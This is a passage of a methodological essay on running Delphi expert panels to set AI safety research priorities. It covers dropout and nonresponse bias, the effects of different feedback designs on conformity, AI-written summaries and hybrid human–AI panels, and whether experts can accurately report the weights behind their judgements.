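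(1 − *r*) × (support among those who answered − support among those who didn't).

If support is 20 percentage points lower among the people missing from a study than among those who take part, attrition of 21 per cent inflates measured support by about 4 points, while nonresponse of 80 per cent inflates it by 16. A study can therefore keep nearly all its members and still misrepresent the field if most of the people it invited never responded.

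Members who drop out have already given one set of answers, which the organiser can still use. In the first example, combining the final answers of the 79 who stayed with the first-round answers of the 21 who left would give 70 per cent again. This correction is imperfect, because those 21 might have changed their minds after reading the others' reasons. The organiser can't make it for people who never took part, because they gave no answers.

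### Are dissenters more likely to leave?

Much of the research on dropout comes from medicine, where doctors, nurses and patients use Delphi studies to agree on a "core outcome set", the minimum list of results that every trial for a disease should measure. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, warn that people with minority opinions may drop out, which would make consensus look stronger than it is. They studied response rates but didn't test whether dissenters leave.

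In the study of home treatment, only 38 of the 74 experts who answered the first round completed the second. The researchers compared the first-round ratings of those who stayed and those who left, and found no significant differences.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers corrected for running many tests by requiring a *p*-value below 0.001. With groups of 38 and 36 people, a test that strict has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation. Smaller differences would usually have gone unnoticed, though they could still change which items reach consensus. Comparing averages also misses dissent at both extremes. If the people who leave include the harshest and the most generous raters, the average stays the same but the spread of answers narrows, which many organisers count as consensus.

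Organisers can also ask people why they left. Of the nine members who missed the second round of *Beyond the canvas*, a Delphi study on how to recognise artistic talent, five cited lack of time, three cited personal reasons and one had lost interest. Nobody mentioned being in the minority, although people may prefer to give a polite excuse. Lack of time can also skew the panel. If a round falls in the weeks before a big model release, the developers will be busier than the academics, and the panel will lose mostly developers even though none of them left over a disagreement.

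Dropout rates can differ widely between groups. In 2022, a British panel of parents, former patients and health professionals rated 164 research questions about newborn care. *National priority setting partnership using a Delphi consensus process* reports attrition of 53.9 per cent among parents and former patients, 47.5 per cent among nurses and allied professionals, and 13.7 per cent among doctors and researchers. In the last round, the clinical groups agreed more with one another than with the parents and patients. Because the group with the most distinct views also lost the largest share of its members, any pooled average shifts towards the doctors' views.

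The effect is easy to calculate for a panel of 50 developers who rate a problem 2.5 on average and 50 safety researchers who rate it 4.5. The pooled average is 3.5. If 23 developers and 43 safety researchers return with the same average ratings as before, roughly the retention of the parents and the doctors, it becomes

(23 × 2.5 + 43 × 4.5)/66 = 3.8.

The problem appears to have gained importance, but only because the panel now has nearly twice as many safety researchers as developers. This can happen even if nobody left because of an unpopular view.

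Dropout rates don't always differ much between groups. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017), a guide to developing core outcome sets, describes a study of surgery for oesophageal cancer that recruited 126 surgeons and nurses and 185 patients. Between the first two rounds, 15 per cent of the professionals and 17 per cent of the patients dropped out.

### What makes people stop answering

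Gargon and colleagues analysed 31 Delphi studies with 72 separate panels to see which features of a study were associated with lower response rates. They compared second-round response rates because the reports counted first-round invitations too inconsistently to compare. The rates ranged from 45 to 100 per cent and were typically 80 per cent or more, so the 272-expert study's 79 per cent over three rounds is respectable.

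Response rates were 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten additional items in a questionnaire (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.5). By this estimate, cutting a questionnaire from 105 items to 40 would raise the response rate by about 9 points, though the gain could be as small as 2 or as large as 16. One clear exception was a postal study that asked about 148 items, the longest list of all, and kept 86 per cent of its members.

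Larger panels also lost a larger share of their members, by about 4 percentage points for every 50 additional members. A larger panel would still keep far more people in total (86 of 100, compared with 45 of 50), so this is no reason to keep a panel small. The difference may be due to recruitment. Teams running smaller panels tended to contact members directly, while those running larger ones often appealed for members through the website of a charity or professional body. Someone who knows the organiser may feel more obliged to finish.

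Gargon and colleagues found no significant association between the number of rounds and how many people answered the second round. This doesn't show that extra rounds cause no dropout, because a third round could affect the response to the second only if members knew it was coming and gave up early. Gargon and colleagues also call their analysis exploratory and say that it can't establish causes.

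The order of the questions can affect who responds. Gargon and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Brookes and colleagues in which health professionals seemed less willing to respond when the clinical items came first. An organiser of an AI panel could test for a similar effect by randomly choosing half the members to see the technical problems first and showing the other half the policy problems first.

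### Shorter surveys, reminders and payment

The simplest way to shorten a survey is to ask each panel member about fewer items. The two largest AI panels let members choose their own topics, which saves time but can leave some topics with hardly any raters. An organiser could instead assign each expert random items from the fields they know. With 105 areas and 60 experts who each rate 25, every area would get about 14 ratings if expertise were evenly spread.

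Organisers can also drop items between rounds. Gargon and colleagues advise setting the criteria for this in advance, because otherwise the organisers' own preferences could influence which problems remain.

Timing is easier to get right. *The COMET Handbook* warns that attrition may rise in the holiday season. O'Brien and colleagues sent their 470 main invitations on 21 December and three reminders in January. They may have received fewer answers as a result, although a survey of AI authors by Grace and colleagues, which they cite for comparison, had a response rate of only 15 per cent.

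Reminders help, but not enough to solve the problem. Earlier research on surveys, cited by Gargon and colleagues, found that they raise the odds of a response by more than a quarter. An increase of a quarter would take a response rate from 20 to about 24 per cent. *Core Outcome Set development for LEPtospirosis trials (COS-LEP)*, a plan for an international panel, allows up to three reminders in each four-week round, each including the response rate so far. It also sets a target response rate of 80 per cent for every group of members. A target for each group is more useful than an overall one, because a panel with 90 safety researchers and 10 developers could lose every developer and still have a 90 per cent response rate.

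O'Brien and colleagues suggest offering an honorarium in future. Paying $300 to each of 80 members who finish would cost $24,000, about 0.24% of the $10 million that their survey asked experts to imagine spending. But $300 may mean little to a well-paid engineer, and her employer may not let her accept it. Payment is more likely to keep university researchers on the panel than to bring in the missing developers.

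Public credit is a possible alternative. Saeri and colleagues' paper has 188 authors, many of them panel members, and names dozens of others in its acknowledgements. The prospect of authorship may have helped keep people in the panel for three long rounds, though nobody has tested this. It will appeal less to a company employee who would need permission to put her name to a paper that ranks her employer's risks. Saeri and colleagues also let experts stay anonymous.

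### Inviting people back

Studies differ in how they treat members who miss a round. Under the plan in *Core Outcome Domains for early phase clinical trials*, a study of tinnitus treatments, only people who have answered at least 40 per cent of the previous round may continue, and the researchers remove everyone else's data. This keeps out people who barely took part, but it also permanently excludes people who were busy for just one month. In *Beyond the canvas*, only the 111 people who had completed the second round received the third, so the five who had been short of time could not return.

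People who miss a round sometimes return for the next. In the study of evidence-based practice, seven of the eight journal editors answered the second round and all eight answered the third. That is only one person, but inviting everyone again takes little effort. A returning member will have missed some of the discussion, so the organiser should send the summaries from both rounds. Inviting people back matters most on a panel with few developers, where losing one or two can noticeably change the group's average.

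### Quotas and separate results

Quotas deal more directly with the shortage of developers. The organiser decides at the start how many people each group needs and recruits until each group is full. The panel in *Emergency care competencies for non–emergency medicine specialists in Japan* had 24 emergency specialists and 24 other doctors in its first round and finished with 21 and 20, so neither group could dominate the pooled result at any stage.

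How many developers would be enough depends on how large a difference the organiser wants to detect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 40 members at the end, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1/40 + 1/40), or 0.22. A gap of half a point would then be more than twice its standard error. To finish with 40 developers, an organiser who matched the response and retention of the 272-expert study would have to invite

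40/(0.197 × 0.787) ≈ 258 people.

At Schuett and colleagues' response rate, 92 invitations would be enough, but the organiser would need personal contacts inside the companies to come close to that rate.

A filled quota doesn't guarantee a representative group. The 40 developers who accept may be those most interested in safety, while the sceptics ignore the invitation. Organisers could check this by putting a single question, such as how important research on deceptive models is, to a sample of people who declined. If their answers resemble the panel's, there is less reason to worry. A rougher check is to compare people who answered at once with those who needed three reminders, which assumes that reluctant respondents resemble people who never respond.

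Weighting the answers afterwards can't replace recruitment. If an organiser counted the nine frontier employees in Saeri and colleagues' study as half the panel, and the other 218 members with a known employer as the other half, the average would be only about as precise as an unweighted average of 35 people's answers. Each of the nine would count for more than 5 per cent of the result, so one unusual answer could change it noticeably.

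Reporting each group separately avoids the need for weights and removes the error that arises when one group loses more members than another. Health researchers do this routinely. In nearly all the studies with several panels that Gargon and colleagues examined, members saw separate results for each group in the second round. Even if half the developers had left, a reader would still see that developers average 2.5 and safety researchers 4.5. Separate results don't show whether the developers who left differed from those who stayed, so the organiser should also publish how many people in each group answered each round and how those who left had rated the items.

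Organisers should decide how to handle a group with too few participants before they see its answers. *Core outcome sets for use in effectiveness trials*, a plan for a mental health study, allows the team to reopen recruitment or send an extra reminder if one group is too small, but requires it to choose before looking at the first round's results. Otherwise, a team might recruit more people only when it disliked the early answers. The plan also lets the team consider merging groups, but merging developers with safety researchers would defeat the purpose of comparing them.

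To find out whether people who drop out hold different views from those who stay, the organiser must link each person's answers across rounds. The plan in *Core outcome research measures in anal cancer (CORMAC)* gives each participant a number for this purpose. On an AI panel, this could make company staff nervous, because anyone holding the list that matches names to numbers could trace a critical answer to the person who gave it. An outside body with no stake in the results could keep the list and pass only the numbered answers to the research team.

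## How seeing the panel's answers changes experts' own

Experts who answer a second time usually agree more than they did at first. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in most of RAND's early experiments, answers varied widely at first and converged markedly over successive rounds. Dissenters who drop out can account for some of this narrowing. The rest comes from people who change their answers, either because they have learned something or because they don't want to be the odd one out. The ratings alone don't show which reason applies, but a funder has reason to prefer the later answers only if the experts learned something.

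### Agreement can grow while accuracy falls

Suppose five experts estimate how many of 100 deceptive AI models a new test will catch. They answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80. The organiser shows them the median, 30, and they answer again. The test later catches 60.

| | Estimates | Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10, 20, 30, 40, 80 | 70 | 30 | 36 |
| All move 30% of the way to the median | 16, 23, 30, 37, 65 | 49 | 30 | 34.2 |
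| Only the two lowest move | 16, 23, 30, 40, 80 | 64 | 30 | 37.8 |

If everyone moves, the range shrinks by 21 points but the mean gets further from 60, because the expert who answered 80 no longer raises it as much. If only the two lowest move, the mean gets closer to 60. Those two had made the largest errors, so the panel gains when the experts who know least are the ones who move.

In general, if expert *i* starts at *x*ᵢ and moves a fraction αᵢ of the way to the median *m*, the mean of *n* experts changes by

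(1/*n*) × Σ αᵢ(*m* − *x*ᵢ).

When every expert moves the same fraction of the way to the median, the mean also moves towards the median, here by 0.3 × (30 − 36) = −1.8. This makes the mean more accurate only if the true value is on the median's side of the mean.

The median stays at 30 throughout, because nobody who moves only part of the way towards it can cross it. Organisers can use this as a rough test. If the same people answer both times and the median shifts, some of them must have gone past it. Seeing a chart of the group's answers gives them little reason to do that, so arguments or second thoughts are more likely causes.

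Even when a panel's mean answer has become less accurate, its members may be right to feel that they have improved. The average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their answers. That average is 24² + 584 = 1,160 in the first round and 25.8² + 286 = 952 after all five members change their answers. The typical member is closer to the truth because the answers are less spread out, but the mean, which organisers usually publish, is further from it.

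### What patients and professionals did with each other's ratings

Researchers can't check priority ratings this way because the ratings have no correct value. They can still test whether people who see different feedback end up with different answers. Feedback can differ, for example, when a panel includes both AI developers and safety researchers, because the organiser must decide whose answers to show each group.

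The nearest tests of that choice come from medicine. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) reports trials run within three Delphi studies. In two of the studies, patients and health professionals chose the outcomes that trials of colorectal cancer surgery and breast reconstruction should measure. In the third, they chose what doctors should discuss with patients before oesophageal cancer surgery. Participants rated each item from 1 to 9 in two rounds. Before the second round, everyone saw their own earlier scores. A random half also saw a summary of their own group's scores, while the other half saw separate summaries for both groups. In all, 675 people gave second-round ratings.

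A group kept an item if at least 70 per cent of its members scored it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15 per cent scored it 1 to 3. The table shows how often patients and professionals agreed, meaning that both kept an item or both dropped it:

| Study | Saw own group's scores | Saw both groups' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 65.2% (30 of 46 items) | 73.9% (34 of 46) |
| Breast reconstruction | 82.4% (28 of 34) | 94.1% (32 of 34) |
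| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 65.5% (19 of 29) | 78.4% (40 of 51) |

The kind of feedback didn't affect how many ratings people changed. They changed about half, except for the professionals in the oesophageal study, who changed more than three quarters. The kind of feedback did affect the final ratings, and in all three studies the two groups agreed more when they had seen each other's scores.

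The oesophageal percentages aren't directly comparable because they cover different lists. People who saw only their own group's scores rated only the items their group had kept after the first round, so patients and professionals had just 29 items in common. People who saw both groups' scores rated all 51, including 22 that one group had already rejected. But on the 29 common items, the gap between patients' and professionals' average scores was also smaller among people who had seen both groups' scores (0.23 points, compared with 0.40), so seeing both does seem to have an effect.

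The extra agreement was mostly about what to leave out. In the colorectal study, the number of items that both patients and professionals kept was 10 with either kind of feedback, while the number that both dropped was 20 with one kind and 24 with the other. In breast reconstruction, seeing both groups' scores raised the number that both kept from 16 to 17 and the number that both dropped from 12 to 15. If developers and safety researchers reacted the same way, they would gain few new shared priorities but would find more problems that neither group wants to put first, which would help a funder shorten the list.

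Brookes and colleagues also report that the spread of scores shrank more among people who saw both groups' scores than among those who saw only their own group's. In the colorectal study, this was only because the people who saw both started further apart. Their average standard deviation fell from 2.25 to 1.73, while the others' fell from 2.07 to 1.73. The difference was clearer in the oesophageal study, where the final values were 1.37 for people who saw both groups' scores and 1.69 for the others. Seeing scores doesn't always bring people closer together. In the breast reconstruction study, the spread rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.66, among people who saw only their own group's scores. The statistical tests for these comparisons treat each item as a separate observation, although the same people rated every item, so the results look more certain than they are.

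Patients in the colorectal study who saw the professionals' average ratings sometimes moved towards them and sometimes away from them. In the first round, patients gave passing blood an average rating of 7, and professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 55 per cent of the patients who had seen both averages rated it as essential, compared with 79 per cent of those who had seen only the patients' average. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did (8, compared with 7), but only 56 per cent of the patients who had seen both averages then rated it as essential, compared with 74 per cent of the others. With about 43 patients in each of these two groups, such a difference has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a few large gaps will arise by luck across 46 items.

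MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, added a third option, which was to pool everyone's scores in one summary. Their trial included 109 patients and 49 professionals, who were choosing outcomes for research on prostate cancer. These are the shares of the 79 outcomes on which patients and professionals agreed:

| What members saw between rounds | First round | Second round |
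|---|---|---|
| Own group's scores | 91% | 92% |
| Both groups' scores, separately | 90% | 90% |
| Both groups' scores, pooled | 84% | 87% |

The type of feedback made no meaningful difference, but the professionals disagreed little to begin with, and only about 16 of them saw each type. The paper's abstract gives 84 per cent as the final figure for pooled feedback, but this seems to be the first-round figure.

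MacLennan and colleagues suggest that feedback matters little when groups already agree, and that separate summaries may be better when they don't. The breast reconstruction study doesn't fit this well. Its two groups agreed on 91 per cent of items after the first round, though under a looser rule for keeping items, and seeing both sets of scores still made a difference of 12 percentage points. The suggestion is plausible even so, and it would mean that the right feedback depends on the question. Schuett and colleagues' respondents endorsed nearly every safety practice, so showing company staff and academics each other's answers could hardly have raised agreement. A panel that had to choose five of the 50 practices would have much more to disagree about.

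### Why people say they changed their scores

None of these trials included people who saw only their own earlier scores, so we can't tell how many of the changes would have happened without feedback. Someone who hesitates between 6 and 7 may give one answer in March and the other in May without learning anything or giving in to anyone.

*"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (Fish, MacLennan and colleagues, 2020) analysed the reasons participants gave for changing their scores in three surveys. The surveys had 967 second-round participants and included the prostate cancer study, so this evidence overlaps with the trial above. Between 84 and 97 per cent of participants changed at least one score. Of the 2,068 reasons that could be classified, 23 per cent were that the person had had time to reflect, which doesn't require feedback. Another 21 per cent were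 "vicarious thinking", or trying to see the matter from someone else's point of view.

Fish and colleagues link vicarious thinking to feedback because 291 of the 424 reasons in this category mentioned other people's scores. But a person who writes that others' scores influenced her may just have moved her own scores closer to theirs without imagining their situation, so at least part of this category could be conformity. Many participants gave no reason at all, including about 70 per cent of those in the largest survey.

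Professionals gave reasons of this kind more often than patients did in all three surveys. Across the surveys, 103 reasons mentioned only patients' scores, while 14 mentioned only professionals' scores. A surgeon has good reason to defer to patients about what it's like to live with the effects of an operation. It's less clear that AI developers and safety researchers would defer to each other, because each group may think the other lacks the relevant facts. The health studies may therefore overstate how far the two groups would move towards each other.

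The surveys also don't clearly support waiting months between rounds of an AI panel. Fish and colleagues point out that reflection was the most common reason in the study with the longest gap, 19 weeks. But its share rose with the length of the gap only among patients. Among professionals, it was 21 or 22 per cent whether the gap was four, eight or 19 weeks. The studies differed in other ways too.

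In each survey, more outcomes reached consensus in the second round than in the first, rising from 12 to 14, from 11 to 13, and from 9 to 13. Fish and colleagues see this as support for repeating the questions when the aim is to build consensus. The increases are small for lists of 56 to 79 outcomes. The survey that rose from 11 to 13 also lost 30 per cent of its members between rounds, so some of its new consensus may have come from members leaving rather than changing their answers.

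### Signs of conformity

Organisers can learn more by giving some members reasons without summary statistics. Brookes and colleagues describe an experiment by Meijering and Tobi (2016) in which some participants received only reasons and others received both. Both groups changed their opinions to a similar degree, but those who saw only reasons agreed less afterwards. The statistics seem to have drawn people together more than the reasons did. This fits the 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, in which reasons alone changed people's answers less often but to better effect.

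Bolger and Wright's *Improving the Delphi process* reviews research in social psychology and concludes that Delphi panelists still face both normative and informational pressure to agree, even though they answer anonymously. Normative pressure is the wish to fit in. Informational pressure comes from the assumption that a majority probably knows something, which is often sensible because a colleague's estimate is evidence.

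Bolger and Wright warn that panel members may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status, although confidence is not a reliable sign of expertise. Written comments can convey both confidence and status. In the 272-expert study by Saeri and colleagues, one member supported an estimate about discrimination by writing, "I see this on my research in AI fairness and safety". Another wrote, "I cannot overstate how much more responsible the 'upstream' actors are". Readers can't check the first member's claim to expertise, and the second member's emphasis isn't evidence of who is responsible.

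Other members of that panel argued back. One complained that colleagues were ignoring users' part in producing toxic content. Another said it was hand-waving to claim that bias comes from developers' choices of data and training, because nobody can trace a particular case of discrimination to a particular choice. These members had clearly read their colleagues' reasons and still disagreed, but people who write rebuttals are probably less likely to conform than people who write nothing.

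Brookes and colleagues cite *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) for a link between greater expertise and less change of opinion, the pattern in the last row of the table of estimates. This is reassuring only if the experts who hold firm are right. A safety researcher and a developer may both be experts, hold opposite views and refuse to change them. The participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk barely changed their views even after long debate.

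### Whose answers developers should see

Suppose a panel has 10 developers, who rate a problem 2.5 on average, and 90 safety researchers, who rate it 4.5. The organiser shows them only the pooled average of 4.3, which is 1.8 points above the developers' average and 0.2 points below the safety researchers'. If everyone then moves a fifth of the way towards 4.3, the developers' average rises to 2.86 and the safety researchers' falls to 4.46. The gap between the groups shrinks from 2 points to 1.6 without anyone offering an argument, and the developers do nine tenths of the moving only because there are fewer of them.

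If members see only their own group's answers, the same process draws developers towards 2.5 and safety researchers towards 4.5. Answers within each group move closer together, but the gap between the groups stays at 2 points. Members might even come to believe that the whole panel agrees with them.

Showing everyone a separate summary of each group's answers avoids these problems. A developer can see that other developers share her view and that safety researchers don't, which gives her a reason to read their comments. Even if nobody changes a rating, each group learns what the other thinks, which is one of the two meanings of aligning expectations. An organiser who wants to measure how much the groups misjudge each other must ask members to predict the other group's answers before showing the summaries, because later predictions would only test memory.

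The health trials modestly support separate summaries, and none found that they did serious harm. But the groups in those trials weren't rivals. A company employee who sees that safety researchers rate a problem two points higher might conclude that the researchers exaggerate, and we can't tell from the trials how likely that is.

Saeri and colleagues required at least 10 ratings of a risk before they treated the result as stable. By that standard, the nine panel members known to work at frontier companies were too few to report as a group.

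A larger AI panel could settle some of this by randomly assigning members to three sets. One would see the two groups' answers separately, another would see the pooled answers, and the third would see only their own earlier ratings. The health trials had no equivalent of the third set, which would show how much people change their ratings when they merely answer twice. The organiser could also give half of each set the written reasons, to separate the effect of arguments from that of numbers.

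### Feedback in the 272-expert study

Saeri and colleagues showed members histograms of the panel's answers, which give more information than averages. An average of 3 on a five-point scale could mean that everyone answered 3 or that half answered 1 and half answered 5, and a histogram shows which.

Severity is harder to display, because each member spread 100 points over five levels of harm. If half the experts put all their points on "minor" and half put all of theirs on "catastrophic", the panel's average is 50 points on each. The average would be the same if every expert split their points evenly between the two. A member who sees only the average therefore can't tell whether her colleagues disagree or are all uncertain. If they disagree, she should look for the facts or assumptions behind the dispute, but if they are all uncertain, more research may be needed.

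Filling in members' earlier answers saved effort and probably reduced random changes by people who couldn't remember what they had said. But someone who skips a question leaves the same record as someone who reads every comment and decides not to change their answer. The patients and professionals in Brookes and colleagues' trials saw their old scores but had to mark new ones. A box labelled "I have reviewed this answer and am keeping it" would distinguish deliberate choices from skipped questions and take only one click.

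Saeri and colleagues argue that repeated rounds help to separate stable consensus from premature convergence. Judging whether theirs did requires knowing how many ratings changed, by how much and in which direction. The paper reports the results after three rounds but doesn't count the changed ratings, so we don't know whether the second and third rounds altered the ranking of risks. If the published data link each member's answers across rounds, anyone could count the changes and check whether any medians shifted among members who answered every time.

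### Summaries written by AI

Saeri and colleagues labelled their digests of members' comments "AI-Generated", and state that they reviewed everything that language models helped to produce.

The digest on AI systems that pursue their own goals shows how a summary can shift the emphasis. It opens with the more worried experts, one of whom forecasts that by 2030 models could carry out engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own. Its last sentence, however, leaves out those who consider serious harm likely and describes a disagreement between those who think the risk unlikely but potentially catastrophic and those who find it implausible. A member who read only that sentence would think the panel less worried than the comments suggest.

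The same summary states that "skepticism dominates" views of whether pragmatic mitigations would be enough. It draws on 12 comments, while 125 members claimed expertise in this risk, and the balance of opinion among those who commented might differ from that of the panel. Giving numbers ("five of the 12 comments") would prevent readers from taking the phrase as a description of the whole panel's views.

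Tired human summarisers make these sorts of errors too, and a language model can process thousands of comments in the month between rounds. The new problem is that readers may be unable to tell how the model chose what to include. An organiser could have two models, or a model and a person, summarise the same comments and give each version to half the panel. If the two halves then changed their ratings differently, the summary would be influencing the result. On an AI panel, the choice of model also matters because the model's maker may have a stake in the answers. Members may reasonably object if one company's model summarises a debate about how much responsibility AI companies bear.

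### Panels with an AI participant

*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) proposes a larger role for AI. A language model collects and summarises the published evidence, a human facilitator checks its work, and a small panel of senior experts contributes practical judgement. The language model also answers the same questions as the experts so that the facilitator can compare their answers. Speed and Metwally hope this will reduce the burden on experts and preserve the conditions they attach to their answers, which are lost when only a percentage of agreement is reported.

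They tested the idea in three stages with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- The model tried to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert statements on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and high blood pressure, and matched 95 per cent of them.
- The model and six clinicians answered the same 20 questions about chronic insomnia. They agreed on the direction of the answer in 95 per cent of cases, or 19 of the 20.
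- Two panels of six senior experts answered 143 questions about endurance training and 159 about strength and mixed training. They reached some form of consensus on more than 90 per cent.

The match with published statements is less impressive than it sounds, because the model's training data may have included the published conclusions or later articles that repeated them. The researchers told the model to use only public sources from before each expert group began its work (or, where they didn't know the date, from at least nine months before publication), but an instruction can't remove what a model has already learned. The comparison with the six clinicians avoids part of this problem because their answers were new, but the questions came from one of the same published studies.

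The consensus figure for the training panels depends on a generous definition. "Strong" consensus requires at least 75 per cent agreement, or five of six experts. "Operational" consensus covers 67 to 74 per cent, which a panel of six can reach only by rounding up from 66.7 per cent (four of six). Ratings that vary widely can still count as "conditional" consensus if the facilitator decides that the experts' reasons point to shared conditions. Preserving these conditions is a good idea, but it gives the facilitator a lot of influence over how much agreement the study reports.

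More importantly for the question of feedback, the training panels answered in a single round, so nobody revised their answers after seeing the others'. We therefore can't tell from the study whether AI makes revision better informed or just makes people conform to the model. An independent test is also desirable because Speed and Metwally both did this work at Google Research, and Google makes Gemini.

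An AI participant also seems less suited to setting research priorities than to summarising medical evidence. Speed and Metwally found that the model lacked the practical nuance of people with experience. Much of what developers could add to an AI safety panel is unpublished, such as which safeguards failed in internal tests, so a model restricted to public sources can't supply it. Counting the model as a panel member would give extra weight to views that are already published.

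Giving every member the same AI summary of the evidence before the first round could also bias all their ratings in the same direction. If the summary exaggerates how well existing tests detect deception, everyone may rate that problem too low, and averaging won't remove the shared error. An organiser can guard against this by collecting ratings before members read the summary. Comparing these with later ratings would also show how far the summary had moved them.

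## Whether experts can report their own judgements accurately

Comparing ratings from before and after feedback is useful only if the ratings express what members think. Suppose a safety researcher rates a project on detecting deception in AI models 4 out of 5. She writes that she chose 4 because the problem is tractable, adds that she is 90 per cent sure, and ticks a box to say that she knows the field. She has now reported four things, and she could be wrong about any of them:

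- Her judgement: she may have misunderstood the question, or the scale may have no place for what she thinks.
- Her reasons: tractability may have had little to do with her choice.
- Her confidence: perhaps only six in ten of the projects she feels 90 per cent sure about will succeed.
- Her competence: she may know the research on deception well and still have no idea how far $10 million would go.

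Experts who are mistaken about the reasons for their judgements can mislead a funder who wants to know what they value, even though this doesn't distort the panel's average as misreading a question does. Psychologists use the term "self-insight" for how closely the reasons or weights people say they use match those their judgements show.

### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their judgements. When someone asks them for a reason, they work out a plausible cause, and the result feels to them like a memory. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when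 the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

People also report influences that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. Of them, 55 per cent said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had made no detectable difference to the ratings.

Another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, is closer to what a panel does. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, including whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had influenced their ratings. Their accounts had a correlation with the actual effects of 0.94 for intelligence, but only −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how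 sympathetic she would be to clients and 0.11 for how flexible she was. Other women, who had not read the file and guessed how such details would affect them, gave very similar answers, which were about as accurate as the readers' for each quality.

The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each seems to rest on only five pairs of numbers, one for each detail. With five pairs, a measured correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. The resemblance between readers and outsiders is more convincing, because it appeared for all four qualities, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.99. It suggests both groups relied on the same common-sense ideas about what makes a person seem intelligent or likeable.

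Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies show that people often fail to report such influences when asked seconds or minutes later, not that they can never report them. The article became famous, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues complained in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that no experimental programme was continuing its work.

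Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that accuracy depends on what people have to report and when. In their model, people can report what they are attending to at the moment, because it is in short-term memory. If the question comes later, or concerns something they never attended to, they have to reconstruct or infer the answer. Ericsson and Simon recommend asking people to think aloud while they work, and they had three objections to the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed:

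- People could answer many of the questions without consulting their memories at all. "Why do you suppose you took more shock than average?" invites a theory.
- Some questions concerned things that nobody could remember, such as how a person would have reacted under different conditions.
- In most of the studies, too much time had passed for the relevant thoughts to remain in short-term memory.

Ericsson and Simon also cite experiments in which reports and behaviour matched almost perfectly. In one, people who stated a rule before placing a card put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But a rule for sorting cards is much simpler than a judgement about a research programme. Ericsson and Simon also accept that people report less about steps that have become automatic with practice, and that chess grandmasters tend not to mention thoughts that lead them straight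 to a move. An experienced reviewer who recognises a weak proposal at once may have no intermediate steps to report.

The two articles' implications for panels differ less than their titles suggest. Both give reason to expect unreliable answers when a form asks members to explain their ratings in general terms after they have rated 20 problems. Ericsson and Simon would put more trust in comments that members make while they are deciding. This is not a case against sharing written reasons between rounds, because a reason can be a good argument even if it is a poor account of why someone gave a rating.

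Panel members' reports of changing their minds may be unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970) in which people wrote essays against their own views and then moved towards the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants gave their new opinion. A Delphi organiser should therefore measure change by comparing recorded answers, rather than by asking members whether they have changed their minds. The reasons patients and doctors gave for revising their scores, such as having had time to reflect, are open to the same doubt.

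### How to recover an expert's weights

Researchers can measure self-insight without relying on anyone's memory. They ask an expert to judge many cases with known features, calculate how strongly each feature affected her judgements, and compare these weights with the ones she says she uses.

Suppose an organiser writes eight research proposals. Each proposal states its importance and tractability, which are either 2 or 4 on a five-point scale, and its cost, which is either $2 million or $10 million. The eight proposals cover every combination. An expert then rates, from 0 to 100, how strongly she would support funding each one:

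| Importance | Tractability | Cost | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $2 million | 82 |
| 4 | 4 | $10 million | 58 |
| 4 | 2 | $2 million | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | $10 million | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | $2 million | 48 |
| 2 | 4 | $10 million | 32 |
| 2 | 2 | $2 million | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | $10 million | 20 |

A regression finds the numbers *b* that make the equation

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × importance + *b*₂ × tractability + *b*₃ × cost

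fit her ratings as closely as possible, by minimising the sum of the squared errors. Because every combination appears once, we can get the same answer by comparing averages. The four important proposals average 65 and the four less important ones 35, a difference of 30 points. The difference is 10 points for tractability (55 and 45) and 20 for cost (60 for the cheap proposals and 40 for the expensive ones). The three effects add up to 60, so importance has 50 per cent of the weight, tractability 17 per cent and cost 33 per cent.

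Suppose she had said that she gives importance 40 per cent of the weight, tractability 40 per cent and cost 20 per cent. She would have overstated the weight she gives tractability by 23 percentage points and understated the other two.

Scores calculated from her stated weights would still have a correlation of 0.89 with her ratings, because both sets of weights favour projects that are important, tractable and cheap. The mismatch shows when a funder has to trade one feature for another. For example, her stated weights give the same score to two $2 million projects, one important but hard and the other minor but easy, yet she rated the first 70 and the second 48. A funder who collected only her stated weights would not learn that she prefers the important project.

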